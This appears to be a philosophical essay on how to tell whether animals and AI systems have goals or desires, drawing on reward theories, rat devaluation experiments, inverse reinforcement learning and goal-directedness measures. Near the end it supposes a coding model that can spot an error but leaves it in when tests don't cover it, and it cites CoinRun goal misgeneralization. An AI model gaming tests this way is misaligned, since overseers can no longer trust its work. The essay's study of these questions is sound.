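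In *Pleasure and Desire*, Carruthers also explains desire through pleasure. He takes a desire to be a representation of an action or outcome, with pleasure built into the representation. Unlike many philosophers, he thinks pleasure can be unconscious, as when the gut signals that sugar and fat have arrived. This makes his theory easier to apply to animals, but it also makes pleasure harder to distinguish from a reward signal.

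Hedonic theories have the most trouble explaining addicts who crave a drug but see nothing good in it. Tan notes that the opioid users who worked for morphine they called placebo had to press a lever 3,000 times within 45 minutes to get it. Unless habit explains all that pressing, a defender of the hedonic theory has to show that they still enjoyed imagining the dose, and their ratings don't indicate that they did.

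### What a learning history is for

Schroeder's theory grew out of work by Fred Dretske, who supervised his dissertation. Dretske asked how a state inside an animal comes to have a meaning and a function. Suppose a bird has a visual state that occurs when red pellets are in view. The bird pecks at a pellet, finds it good to eat, and learns to peck whenever it is in that state. The state now causes pecking partly because it occurred when red pellets were in view during learning. In Dretske's view, it has therefore gained the function of indicating red pellets, and the pecking is an action that a thought controls.

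Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that this account is too broad. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to label pictures through training that compared its answers with the correct ones. One of its internal patterns occurs with pictures of pandas, and training connected that pattern to the label "panda". By Dretske's criteria, labeling the picture would be an action, but AlexNet does not seem to pursue anything.

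Butlin distinguishes AlexNet from reinforcement learning systems because its answers never affected which picture came next. In reinforcement learning, an action usually changes the next situation, and training can credit the action for later rewards. A game-playing system may thus learn to give up a few points now to reach a position where it can win many more. Butlin proposes that a system has goals only if it learned to produce its outputs through a process that is sensitive to their consequences and works to increase some kind of feedback over a whole episode.

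This excludes some systems that look like agents. A program that learns which of several slot machines pays best does not generally qualify, because its choices do not change its situation. A network trained to copy every move of a reinforcement learner does not qualify either, even if the two behave identically. Butlin also accepts that if a perfect replica of a human formed by chance in a swamp, it would not be an agent at first.

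Language models are a borderline case. Butlin denies goals to models trained only to predict the next word, since their predictions do not affect what they read next in training. Reinforcement learning on whole responses is harder to classify because it depends on what counts as an action. If the whole response is one action, the model resembles the slot-machine program. But if each word is an action, every word changes the situation for the next one, and the final score evaluates the whole sequence. Butlin's reasons seem to favor the word-by-word description. The choice matters little for models trained over many turns with a live verifier, because each draft affects the feedback they see next.

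A learning history can also help distinguish between candidate goals. The rat kept pressing the lever because pressing produced food, so the function of the press is to produce food, as the function of a heart is to pump blood. Producing the dispenser's click is not the function of the press unless the click also reinforced the pressing. Even if it didn't, the rat might by now be pressing for the click. Butlin offers his account as a standard for judging whether a system's actions succeed, not as an account of what a person has in mind or of how goal-directed actions differ from habits.

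### Switching off the reward signal

Suppose developers finish training a model, disconnect the grader and release the model with its parameters fixed. It responds to every prompt exactly as it did at the end of training. Has it lost its desires?

On the reward theory, a model seems to lose its desires when training ends, because nothing it represents can then contribute to a reward signal. If the developers had only paused training, the model could be compared to a person asleep, but that comparison does not fit a copy running on someone else's computer without any training code. It is also doubtful that the model ever had desires, since the grader that produced the reward was outside it. Tan argues for machine desires using actor-critic systems, in which one part chooses actions and another evaluates them.

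Pober's theory gives a less clear answer. He requires an agent to expect reward, and he identifies a desire with a state that uses cues as a basis for learning signals. A released agent that still chooses actions by estimating their value meets the first requirement but not the second, because it has no learning signals. A language model scored against the average of its own attempts may meet neither, because the training program calculates the average and the model need not expect anything.

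On other accounts, a model could keep its agency or desires after training ends. Butlin still counts a system as an agent then, because its outputs result from the right kind of learning. Holton and Berridge distinguish the signal that forms a desire from the lasting setting it leaves behind, which they are willing to call a desire. If a similar setting can exist in a trained network, disconnecting the grader would not remove it.

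On a hedonic theory of desire, the grader matters only if the model has feelings and the grader affects them. Butlin's *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience* separates the question of what a system needs to have experiences that feel good or bad from the question of what it needs to be conscious. We can't answer either question from the reward numbers in a training log.

A network like Jensen's can still learn when its parameters are fixed, by using rewards that it receives as inputs. A reward theorist might look for a reward system in such a network's changing activity. That system could reward different things from those the grader rewarded in training.

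For a network with no such internal learning, I find the reward theory's answer hard to accept. Imagine a woman who permanently loses the ability to learn from reward but still cooks the meals she likes, visits her friends and saves for a house. She might be slow to adjust if her tastes or circumstances changed, but it would be strange to say that she no longer wanted the house.

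## Testing for a goal by changing the outcome's worth

The woman who could no longer learn from reward would presumably stop saving for her house if she heard that the city was about to demolish it. We could then conclude that she had been saving for the house without knowing anything about her reward system. Psychologists test animals in a similar way, by changing how much an outcome is worth to the animal, or whether the animal's action produces it, and seeing whether the action changes to match.

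Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, restate their 1990 standard for explaining an animal's action by belief and desire. Researchers should do so only if experiments show that the action depends on both a belief that it causes an outcome and a current desire for that outcome. Without such a standard, people ascribe purposes too freely, and can describe even a sunflower turning to the light as wanting the sun. They think claims about what animals believe and desire will be credible only when researchers can specify the conditions under which such claims are unacceptable.

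*GOALIATH*, which sets out a theory of goal-directed behavior, argues that these criteria carry unnecessary theoretical assumptions. That may be true of the words "belief" and "desire", but the experiments require only that something in the rat connects pressing with food and that something tracks what the food is worth now.

### Making the food worthless

The test for desire is outcome devaluation. *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981) reported the first successful version. The experimenters trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and gave them a second type for free. They then made one group averse to the food it had earned, and a control group averse to the free food, by letting the rats eat that food and then injecting them with lithium chloride, which made them ill. Finally, they gave the rats the lever again, but pressing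 it produced no food.

In both experiments, the rats that had developed an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the control rats. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so having been ill does not explain the difference.

The last stage has to run without food because, if pellets were delivered, a rat with no idea of what the lever produces could learn to stop pressing during the test. Suppose such a rat stores one number for pressing, which training has raised to 1, and after each press moves it halfway toward the value of the result. A pellet is worth 1 to a control rat and −1 to a rat that now finds it disgusting.

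| Presses in the test | Pellets given, averse rat | Pellets given, control rat | No pellets, averse rat | No pellets, control rat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | −0.75 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

If pressing delivers pellets, the two rats differ after a single press and the averse one looks as if it had a goal, but if no pellets come, both give up at the same rate. A rat that knows pressing brings pellets, and that pellets are now disgusting, can press less from the start.

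Experimenters can also devalue a food by letting the animal eat its fill of it. In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, rats learned to press two levers for two different foods. After filling up on one food, they pressed its lever less than the other during a five-minute test in which neither lever delivered food, whether or not they had earlier received cocaine. A choice between two levers is a cleaner test than a single lever because tiredness or general fullness should reduce pressing on both.

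### Making the food free

The second test, contingency degradation, concerns the belief that the action causes the outcome. Blaisdell (2017), in *Cognitive Dimension of Operant Learning*, groups tests of this kind with devaluation as ways to tell goal-directed actions from habits. The experimenter leaves the food as good as ever but makes it arrive whether or not the animal acts. What matters is a difference between two chances:

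effect of pressing = chance of food with a press − chance of food without one

Suppose a press in any given second has a 5% chance of bringing a pellet, and no pellets come without a press. The difference between the two probabilities is 0.05. If the experimenter adds free pellets, with the same 5% chance in every second without a press, the difference falls to zero. Food still follows a press as often as before, so a mechanism that strengthens whatever comes just before food would keep strengthening the press, but an animal that presses because it believes pressing produces food should press less.

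The animal might also press less because it is full or busy eating. Experimenters can control for most of this by training two actions for two foods and giving only one food for free, although the animal may still tire of that food.

A harsher version makes the action counterproductive. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) delivered a sweet drink every 20 seconds but restarted the timer whenever a mouse pressed the lever. A mouse that didn't press the lever for an hour would get 180 drinks, and one that pressed every 15 seconds would get none.

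Heyes and Dickinson describe a pigeon in a similar situation. A small visual stimulus had reliably signaled food, and the pigeon had come to peck at it. The experimenters then withheld the food on every trial in which the pigeon pecked. The pigeon eventually stopped, but this meant that food followed the stimulus again, and the pigeon went back to pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials.

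The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff had suggested that an animal in this position may believe that approaching works, since it still gets food some of the time. The order of events counts against this, because the pigeon got food by not pecking, and getting the food started it pecking again. Like the salt rats' gnawing, its pecking is poor evidence that an animal is acting to bring about an outcome.

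### How an action becomes a habit

An action that passes the devaluation test early in training may fail it later. Manusky and colleagues trained 27 mice to press a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. In the main stage, the first press after an interval averaging 30 seconds earned a drink. One group had one session a day for two days, and the other for seven. Before each test, a mouse could drink freely for 45 minutes, either the flavor it had worked for or the other one. It then had ten minutes with a lever that produced no drink.

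The mice with two sessions pressed much less when they had had their fill of the flavor they had worked for (p < 0.0001). The mice with seven sessions pressed about equally on both days (p = 0.63). When pressing delayed the drink, they also pressed more than the briefly trained mice and got fewer drinks. Psychologists call such behavior a habit, a response that the situation triggers regardless of what the outcome is now worth.

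Dickinson proposed in 1985 that habits develop when an animal stops experiencing a correlation between how much it acts and how much reward it gets. Repetition alone does not seem to produce them. Interval schedules like the one for these mice make this loss of correlation likely. If the interval is random, a mouse that presses every 10 seconds gets about 102 drinks an hour, and one that presses five times as often gets about 116, or 14% more. If a fixed number of presses earned each drink, the faster mouse would get five times as many.

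Bouton (2021) offers a different explanation in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*. In one common procedure, where the lever is always available, rats form a habit after about 360 rewarded presses. Bouton's group instead rewarded presses only during a 30-second tone, and their rats still passed the devaluation test after about 1,054 rewarded presses. On that schedule, a rat could earn food in only about half the tones. When the group made at least one pellet available in every tone, without changing the total number of pellets, the rats formed a habit. Bouton suggests that animals stop paying attention to what they are doing once the reward is fully predictable. But when the cue was the lever itself sliding into the box, rats formed a habit whether or not the reward was certain, and Bouton doesn't have a complete explanation for this.

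Moving a rat to a different box, or giving it unexpected food, can make a habit goal-directed again. The rat must therefore have kept its knowledge of the lever and the food even while that knowledge was not controlling its pressing. So it can be misleading to say that a rat has or lacks the goal of getting pellets, because the same rat may press for pellets in one box and out of habit in another.

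It is less clear how well this picture applies to people. In 2018, de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to induce habits in people in the laboratory. People do have habits outside the laboratory, so the failures may reflect the methods more than how people form habits. But they make it risky to assume that a well-practiced human action has lost its goal just because a rat's might have.

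### Tasting the food in a new state

A hungry rat works harder for sugar than a full one, but often only after it has eaten the sugar while hungry. Psychologists call this incentive learning. Heyes and Dickinson use it to show how a researcher could wrongly conclude that a rat has no goal. The researcher might make rats thirsty instead of hungry, see no change in how hard they work for sugar water, and decide that they are not working for it. But the rats' behavior does change with thirst if they have already had both the sugar water and the food pellets while thirsty.

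In *Distinct opioid circuits determine the palatability and the desirability of rewarding events*, Wassum, Ostlund and colleagues (2009) examined what rats learn from the taste of sugar water. They trained rats that had gone only 2 hours without food to press one lever for access to a second, which delivered sugar water. Some of the rats then had free sugar water after 23 hours without food. The next day, when they were just as hungry, they could press the levers again but got no sugar water. They pressed the first lever far more than rats that had never gone more than 2 hours without food during the experiment.

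Some rats received naloxone, which blocks opioid receptors, in one of three brain regions just before the free sugar. The researchers measured how fast the rats licked, as a sign of how much they liked the taste. The next day, they measured how much the rats pressed without the drug.

| Where the naloxone went | Did hunger make the rats lick faster? | Did hungry rats press more the next day? |
|---|---|---|
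| No naloxone | yes | yes |
| Nucleus accumbens shell | no | yes |
| Ventral pallidum | no | yes |
| Basolateral amygdala | yes | no |

The rats in the last row did not work harder for the sugar, even though they were hungry during the test and had apparently enjoyed it more the day before. Naloxone in the amygdala just before the test made no difference if the rats had tasted the sugar without the drug, so once a rat has learned the sugar's new worth, it seems able to use that knowledge without the receptors naloxone blocks.

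The evidence that naloxone stopped hunger from improving the taste is weaker. The researchers calculated that the data favored "no increase in licking" by only about two to one for the nucleus accumbens and three to one for the ventral pallidum. Still, the opposite pattern in the amygdala makes it unlikely that pleasure and worth are the same quantity. In the psychologists' sense, then, desiring an outcome means having assigned it a worth that guides action, which can differ from liking it.

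### Why cues can change faster than actions

The salt rats in the Dead Sea experiment, by contrast, approached their lever without first tasting salt in the new state. Dickinson and Balleine (1994), in *Motivational control of goal-directed action*, explain such differences with two processes. A cue for food or salt attracts an animal according to its present need, even if it has never experienced the outcome in that state. But the worth that guides a goal-directed action changes only when the animal experiences the outcome in the new state.

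Experiments with illness at first gave conflicting results. When Balleine and Dickinson made rats ill once after sugar, the rats kept pressing a lever for it as before unless they had tasted the sugar again in the meantime. Robert Rescorla found that rats cut back even without another taste. The results may differ because of how close the action was to the food. Balleine and Dickinson's rats had to push open a panel to reach the sugar after pressing the lever, while Rescorla's had no panel to push.

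Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) tested this in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*. Thirsty rats had to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sugar water. Eight rats received lithium chloride, which made them ill, straight after a session with sugar, and eight received it six hours later, too late to associate the illness with the sugar. The next day, with no sugar available, the first group performed the second action less than the other group but the first action just as often. In a further experiment, every rat became ill straight after the sugar, and half then tasted it again with the chain and lever removed. The rats that tasted it again performed the first action less than the rest.

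Someone who got sick after eating oysters may book a table at the same restaurant and feel revolted only when the oysters arrive.

Balleine and colleagues consider two main explanations. The sight of the lever just before the sugar may act as a cue that loses its effect as soon as illness devalues the sugar, while the earlier action depends on the sugar's worth, which the rat has yet to update. Alternatively, the last action may be linked to the sugar's most striking features, which illness devalues first, and the earlier action to vaguer ones. Other experiments favor the first explanation. A separately trained cue for food increased the last action but not the first. Damage to the shell of the nucleus accumbens removed the influence of cues but left rats sensitive to devaluation, and damage to its core did the reverse.

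If the first explanation is right, the behavior that responds fastest to a change in worth may be the least goal-directed. Dayan and Berridge note that a cue triggers its response regardless of what the response achieves. Showing that an action has a goal therefore requires both sensitivity to devaluation and evidence that the animal is acting because of what the action produces.

### What passing and failing establish

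Robinson and Berridge object to calling every response that survives devaluation a habit. Surviving devaluation shows only that the behavior lacks sensitivity to the outcome's worth, and something other than habit could keep an animal pressing. One possibility is strong cue-triggered "wanting". Edward Tolman, who pioneered this way of identifying goal-directed actions, offered another. He thought that overtraining distorted an animal's expectations. Robinson and Berridge also doubt that habit explains addiction, since people who need drugs must make new plans every day to find money and dealers.

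Brain evidence doesn't settle the matter. When Manusky and colleagues silenced neurons in the dorsolateral striatum, a region long associated with habit, heavily trained mice became sensitive to devaluation again. But Robinson and Berridge point out that the same region adds to the pull of reward cues. Silencing it might have weakened an attraction to the lever that had been masking the mice's interest in the drink. Bouton notes that a rat pressing out of habit would refuse the pellet if offered it. This makes it hard to believe the rat strongly wants to eat the pellet, though it could still be drawn to the lever.

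I think the objection is right about rats that fail the test but mostly doesn't apply to those that pass. A rat that keeps pressing the lever may be acting from habit, may be strongly attracted to the lever, or may not yet have updated how much it values the food. But if it presses less once the food is disgusting, and also once the food comes without pressing, then its pressing depended on both the food's worth and what pressing did, so getting the food was a goal of the pressing. This conclusion doesn't require measuring dopamine, and it would hold equally for an animal that had none.

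The result also narrows down the rat's goal. A rat that pressed for the click of the dispenser should have kept pressing, since the click never made it ill. The pellets also contained as many calories as before, so the rat was not pressing for calories alone. The dopamine burst is harder to rule out, because if disgusting food no longer produces a burst, a rat that pressed for the burst and could foresee this would stop too.

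Jensen's simulated agents went through something close to a devaluation test when the reward on the grid moved, and the agent that had learned only a value for each square failed it. A trained neural network with fixed parameters can't do the slow relearning that the no-food rule guards against, but one that receives rewards as inputs could still adapt during the test, so the tester should withhold them. Lowering the outcome's worth is harder than in an animal, because a network can't be fed until it is full or made ill. The tester could instead change an input that represents a need or, for a language model, provide new information about what its grader rewards.

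## Why behavior alone fits many goals

Every devaluation test depends on a prediction. If a rat presses a lever to get pellets, it should press less once pellets disgust it. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system has particular beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict its behavior by treating it as a rational agent that has them.

Dennett distinguished three ways to predict a chess program's next move. An observer could calculate what every transistor will do, study the code to work out what the programmers designed the program to do, or assume that the program wants to win and expect a move that would help it win. Most opponents use the third method, which Dennett called the intentional stance. It requires no knowledge of reward signals, whereas the reward theory of desire depends on what drives the system's learning.

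The standard objection to crediting a system with goals whenever they predict its behavior is that this test is too easy to pass. A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns on the heating at 18, and we can predict this by supposing that it wants the room at 20 and believes the room is colder. Few people think a thermostat really wants anything.

Dennett accepted the thermostat as a very simple case and denied that there is a sharp line between it and us. He also thought its "desire" had very little content. Nothing in the thermostat makes that desire about the room, because the same device could be connected to a boiler or a bath without any internal change. A system with more senses and more ways to act fits fewer descriptions, because each description has to predict much more behavior correctly. Dennett also excluded objects for which the intentional stance adds nothing, such as a lectern, since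 we can predict that it will stay where it is without saying that it wants to.

On this view, complex behavior should leave few goals that fit it. The mathematics of inferring goals suggests that this is too optimistic.

### Many rewards for one policy

Inverse reinforcement learning turns the usual problem around, starting from a policy and looking for a reward that the policy would maximize. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterized all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. If the reward depends only on the situation, a policy is optimal when, in every situation,

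expected V(next) after the policy's action ≥ expected V(next) after any other action

where V is the value of a situation under that policy. Suppose the reward is 1 in every situation and γ is 0.9. Then V is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 everywhere. Both sides of the condition are 10, so it holds for every policy. A rat that presses the lever, a rat that runs in circles and a rat that sleeps are all doing as well as they possibly can. As *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes, researchers often use this example to show that the problem has no unique solution.

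We could exclude constant rewards by hand, but many other rewards would still fit the behavior. For example, a reward for the pellet and a reward for the dispenser's click each make pressing optimal, as long as the pellet and click come together.

Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell had found a different kind of ambiguity in 1999. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each situation, and change the reward to

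r′ = r + γΦ(next) − Φ(now)

Any behavior that was optimal before is still optimal. For example, a rat walks to a lever and presses it for a pellet with a reward of 1. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9, and let the potential Φ be 5 at the lever and 0 everywhere else.

| What the rat does | Original rewards | Discounted sum | Changed rewards | Discounted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walks to the lever and presses it | 0, then 1 | 0.9 | 4.5, then −4 | 0.9 |
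| Walks to the lever and leaves | 0, then 0 | 0 | 4.5, then −5 | 0 |

The rat gains just as much by pressing the lever as before, because the potential it collects on arrival cancels out when it moves on. Yet the changed rewards alone would suggest that it loves reaching the lever and hates pressing it. The prediction error is a special case in which Φ is the value function, so while the rat's values stayed fixed, its choices could not show whether it was maximizing reward or the sum of its errors.

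The three researchers also proved that this guarantee holds no matter how actions lead from one situation to the next, and that no other added term of this kind comes with the same guarantee. An experimenter would therefore learn nothing about Φ by moving the lever or rebuilding the cage.

### When the agent may be making mistakes

These results assume that the agent chooses optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) acknowledge in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer can remove much of the ambiguity by watching such an agent in many different environments. But they focus on agents that may not be rational. They describe an agent as a reward R and a planner p that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill, biases and errors. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R), and has to infer both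 R and p from it.

Inferring a system's goals from its behavior is impossible without further assumptions. For any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. In the simplest case, someone faces two buttons and always presses the left one. Let the reward R be 1 for the left button and 0 for the right.

| Explanation | Worth of left | Worth of right | How the person chooses |
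|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer of R | 1 | 0 | takes the higher |
| Minimizer of −R | −1 | 0 | takes the lower |
| Fixed reflex | 0 | 0 | presses left regardless |

All three explanations predict every press. (A minimizer of R itself would press the right-hand button.) But they would lead someone who wants to help to act very differently. An assistant that accepted the second explanation would conclude that the person keeps making a mistake, and would press the right-hand button for them.

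Swapping what the buttons do would distinguish a simple reflex from concern for the outcome, because only a person who cared about the outcome would switch buttons. But a minimizer of −R would switch too, so the test would not rule it out. One could also extend the reflex explanation to include a response to the swapped buttons. A list of responses that covered every situation would predict everything the person does without mentioning a goal.

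Preferring the simplest explanation does not help us choose among the three in the table, because all of them are about as short as an explanation can be. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs the explanation. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to generate the policy, so it cannot be much shorter than a description of the policy itself. The reflex explanation adds only a reward of zero to that description. The other two need little more, since we can define R as 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else.

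A realistic account of a person's wants and biases would probably be longer. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. To separate this bias from how much people like chocolate, the account would have to specify the size of the bias for each product.

Armstrong and Mindermann support this last step with qualitative arguments and call it a conjecture. The length of an explanation also depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the realistic account is very short. Their result about reversed goals is harder to avoid, because putting a minus sign in front of both the reward and the planner turns any explanation into its opposite and adds almost nothing to its length.

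Dennett could answer that the intentional stance assumes rationality and so excludes the minimizer from the start. I think this is right about the two buttons. If a system reliably acts to lower a number, the negative of that number seems a better measure of what an outcome is worth to the system than the number itself. But assuming rationality does not help when people make mistakes. Someone who keeps smoking after promising to quit may want cigarettes more than they admit, or may want to quit and keep failing. Both goals are sensible, and the explanations differ only in which part of the behavior counts as the mistake.

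People often agree when they judge each other's desires and mistakes. From this, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what is worth wanting and what counts as roughly rational, and that they cannot have learned all of these assumptions from observation.

### Agents as systems that would adapt

One way to improve on observing behavior is to ask what a system would have done if its actions had had different effects. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as something that would change its policy if its actions led to different results. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water, but by this definition it isn't an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

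In their main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches its intended side with probability 0.75 and the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. We can then change either probability or both.

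| Chance of going where it meant to | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if it goes right | Chance of cheese if it goes left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | right |

If the mouse's choices match the last column once it has learned about each change, it is choosing based on their outcomes. A mouse with a habit of going right would match the last column in only two of the four rows.

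The method can also distinguish a goal from a means to it. Suppose the experimenters make the chance of getting cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. Psychologists use similar contingency tests on rats, but Kenton and colleagues turn the idea into an algorithm. They prove that, under certain assumptions, it correctly identifies every decision in a system and the outcomes those decisions are for.

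Whether something is an agent can depend on how much of its history one includes. If someone replaced a room's heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room got cold, so the thermostat by itself is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues count a training process as an agent but not, in general, the fixed policy it produces. However, a language model with fixed parameters could count as an agent by itself if it changed its plan when a user mentioned that a command now deletes files instead of copying them.

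The algorithm fails in some cases that Kenton and colleagues describe. If a person and a robot assistant have the same goal, it treats all their decisions as those of a single agent. If one agent's choice affects only a second agent's payoff, while the second agent's choice affects the first agent's payoff, the algorithm can miss the first agent. Its results also depend on which variables the researcher includes. A researcher who left the cheese out of the model would conclude that the mouse's goal was to be in a certain square.

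A deeper limitation is that the proof assumes agents always choose optimally. The algorithm discovers which outcomes a system responds to, but we need that assumption to conclude that the system is trying to get more of them. For example, a mouse that reliably avoided cheese would adapt to the ice, just as a mouse seeking cheese would.

### Scoring how well a goal predicts

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, follow Dennett more closely. They measure how much better we can predict a system's behavior by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by guessing at random. The goal takes the form of a utility function U, which assigns a number to each outcome. Because a system can pursue a goal without being good at it, they consider predictions for every level of skill. For a single choice, the predicted probability of an action is

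π_β(action) = exp(β × U(action)) / sum of exp(β × U) over all actions

When β is 0, this formula predicts random choice. The larger β is, the more strongly it predicts the best action, and a negative β favors the worst. The score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is

MEG = highest value over all β of the average of [log π_β(action taken) − log(1 / number of actions)]

Suppose a mouse can smell whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and that U is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. If the mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, the best-fitting β is log 2, or about 0.69, because the formula then gives 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.8 for the correct direction. The average log-probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50, compared with log 0.5 = −0.69 for random guessing, so the score is 0.19.

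| How often the mouse goes toward the cheese | Average log-probability of the best prediction | MEG |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.69 |
| 80% | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| 50% | −0.69 | 0 |
| 20% | −0.50 | 0.19 |

The last row shows the minimizer again. A mouse that usually runs away from cheese scores as high for the goal of getting cheese as a mouse that usually finds it. MacDermott and colleagues note that the measure could give a negative score to any system that does worse than chance, but they kept the simpler version.

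A thermostat that turned the heating on or off correctly at every reading would score 0.69 per reading, the same as a perfect mouse. This fits Dennett's view that simple and complex systems differ in degree. Systems that make more choices, or choose among more options, can reach higher totals.

In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues calculated optimal policies for an agent on a small grid with a cliff. The agent was rewarded for reaching a goal region, which they widened from one square to four. They scored each policy against the actual reward and against the best utility function that a small neural network could find.

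| Squares in the goal region | Score for the actual reward | Score for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

(The second score can fall below the first because the network may not find the best function.) When there were several goal squares, the agent always headed for the nearest ones, so a goal of reaching only those squares predicted its path better than the reward for which the path was optimal. Someone who chose the best-fitting goal would have chosen one that was too narrow.

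MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if an action affects a distant outcome only through a nearer one, the system scores at least as high for the nearer outcome. So if pressing a lever nourishes a rat only by putting food in its mouth, the rat will look at least as goal-directed toward the food as toward nourishment, even if it cares about nourishment.

The choice of outcomes matters even more here than in the method by Kenton and colleagues. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the highest possible score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes would be pointless. But a system may also score low only because nobody thought to measure the outcome it is pursuing.

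The score also reflects only the situations in which the researchers observe the system. In those situations, a wrong goal can predict behavior well because it happens to coincide with the real one. In the game CoinRun, for example, an agent learned to run to the end of the level because the coin had always been there. MacDermott and colleagues suggest calculating the score under interventions like those Kenton and colleagues use, which seems the obvious way to combine the two methods.

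### Interpreting language models

Some philosophers apply Dennett's approach to language models. Interpretationism, as Lederman and Mahowald define it, holds that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behavior well. They consider cases in which a model uses a new name to refer to something. A technology that only passes on what people have written, as a library does, should not be able to do this, but a system with intentions could. They argue that if interpretationism is true, there is evidence that language models have such intentions. They emphasize that the view requires neither consciousness nor intelligence.

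Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reason in the opposite direction. They agree that words need certain kinds of intentions behind them to have literal meaning, but they think language models cannot plausibly have these intentions and conclude that the models' outputs mean nothing. An interpretationist would say this assumes what is in dispute, since the models' apparently meaningful use of words is part of the behavior to be explained.

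A more serious problem for interpretationists is that a language model's behavior may be too disorganized to support any set of desires. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) finds good evidence that language models represent the world, but less conclusive evidence that they have stable dispositions to act. A model may give careful medical advice in one conversation and play a poisoner in the next. We could explain both by saying that it wants to continue the text in a fitting way, but that desire is too general to predict much about what the model will do.

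In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers avoids part of this problem by ascribing mental states to something smaller than the model. He argues that we talk to a virtual entity that belongs to a particular conversation, so the doctor and the poisoner are different agents. This makes each agent's behavior more coherent, but it leaves much less behavior from which to infer each agent's goals, and a short conversation usually fits many possible goals.

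Chalmers calls these entities quasi-agents, with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Congdon (2025) explains in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that Chalmers defines a quasi-belief the same way interpretationists define a belief, but as a stipulation rather than a theory of what beliefs are. This lets researchers discuss what a model is pursuing without first deciding whether it has a mind.

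However, we cannot tell from the new terms which quasi-desire to ascribe. Congdon mentions that Claude, Anthropic's language model, seemed to have a quasi-desire to send appreciative emails to famous computer scientists. A single email would be consistent with Claude trying to please the recipient, carry out an instruction, or do what a friendly assistant in its position would do. We could learn more by checking whether Claude still sends such emails when we tell it that the recipient hates them, or when we change its instructions.

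### What changing the situation can settle

Experiments like these can rule out many goals, but some pairs of explanations agree about everything the system would ever do.

| Competing explanations | A change that could separate them |
|---|---|
| Working for the pellet, or for the click | deliver one without the other |
| Acting for an outcome, or out of habit | make the outcome worthless, or reverse what the action does |
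| Wanting to be in a square, or wanting the cheese there | make the cheese independent of the square |
| Wanting the nearest goal square, or any of them | block the nearest one |
| Maximizing a reward, or the same reward with a potential added | none |
| Maximizing R, or minimizing −R | none |

The last two rows matter little if we only want to predict what a system will do. The ambiguity between a goal and a mistake is the one that causes practical trouble. A rat that fails a devaluation test may be acting out of habit, or it may have failed to update the food's worth, and we can't tell which by repeating the test.

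To decide, we need evidence about what the system is able to do. If the rat refuses the pellet when offered it, it has at least learned that the food is disgusting. If a coding model can point out an error when asked, but leaves it in when the tests don't cover it, inability is a poor explanation for the error. To use such evidence, we still have to assume that a system able to do better would usually do so if it had the goal in question, but this is a much weaker assumption than perfect rationality.

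We could also look inside the system. MacDermott and colleagues think that reverse-engineering a neural network might reveal which outcomes it is pursuing, in a way that would still apply in new situations. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that attempts to match a model's internal states with beliefs and desires are too fragile, and that researchers should ground their interpretations in behavior. I think they are right that behavior has to come first, because we call an internal state a desire for pellets on the grounds that it makes the system do what gets pellets. But once behavior has narrowed the possible goals to two or three, knowing which outcome the system represents when it chooses could help decide between them.

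## The argument over whether training makes reward a goal

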